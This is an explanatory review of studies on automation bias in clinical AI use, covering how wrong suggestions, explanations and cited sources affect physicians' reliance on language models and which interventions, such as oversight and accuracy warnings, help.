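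Doctors can follow bad advice even when it comes without any reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

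Explanations can make people more likely to agree with a language model's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers in a question-answering experiment outside medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites similar work by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

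The August 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* had physicians answer questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if none of its sources supported the answer, and 77% of the time if at least one did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a supporting source, and 35% of the time with one.

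With a supporting source, physicians were therefore 43 percentage points more likely to switch to the model's answer when it was right, and 57 points less likely to reject it when it was wrong. At those rates, sources would improve accuracy only if there were more than about four cases where only the model is right for every three where only the physician is right. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Those already inclined to agree with the model may have judged its sources more favorably, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

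*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output removed much of that benefit, and additional chain-of-thought reasoning did not restore it.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious errors inserted by the researchers. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, gives average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for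 the second.

Both groups had access to GPT-4o, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the harm done by using AI, although the newsletter treats it that way. The first group also had correct advice on the cases where the second had wrong advice, so it would have scored higher even if the second group had ignored every error. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice made the physicians do worse than they would have alone. It also didn't compare wrong diagnoses with and without an explanation, so the effect of the reasoning remains unknown.

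The most encouraging result comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of its hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, and some were easy to check, such as a heart scan feature that the report didn't mention. A chain of reasoning that uses only real findings but weighs them badly would be harder to catch.

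Doctors may also do better with a warning from outside the chain of thought. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. That group scored significantly higher for diagnostic reasoning, but because it saw both kinds of information, the trial can't show how much the warnings about individual cases contributed.
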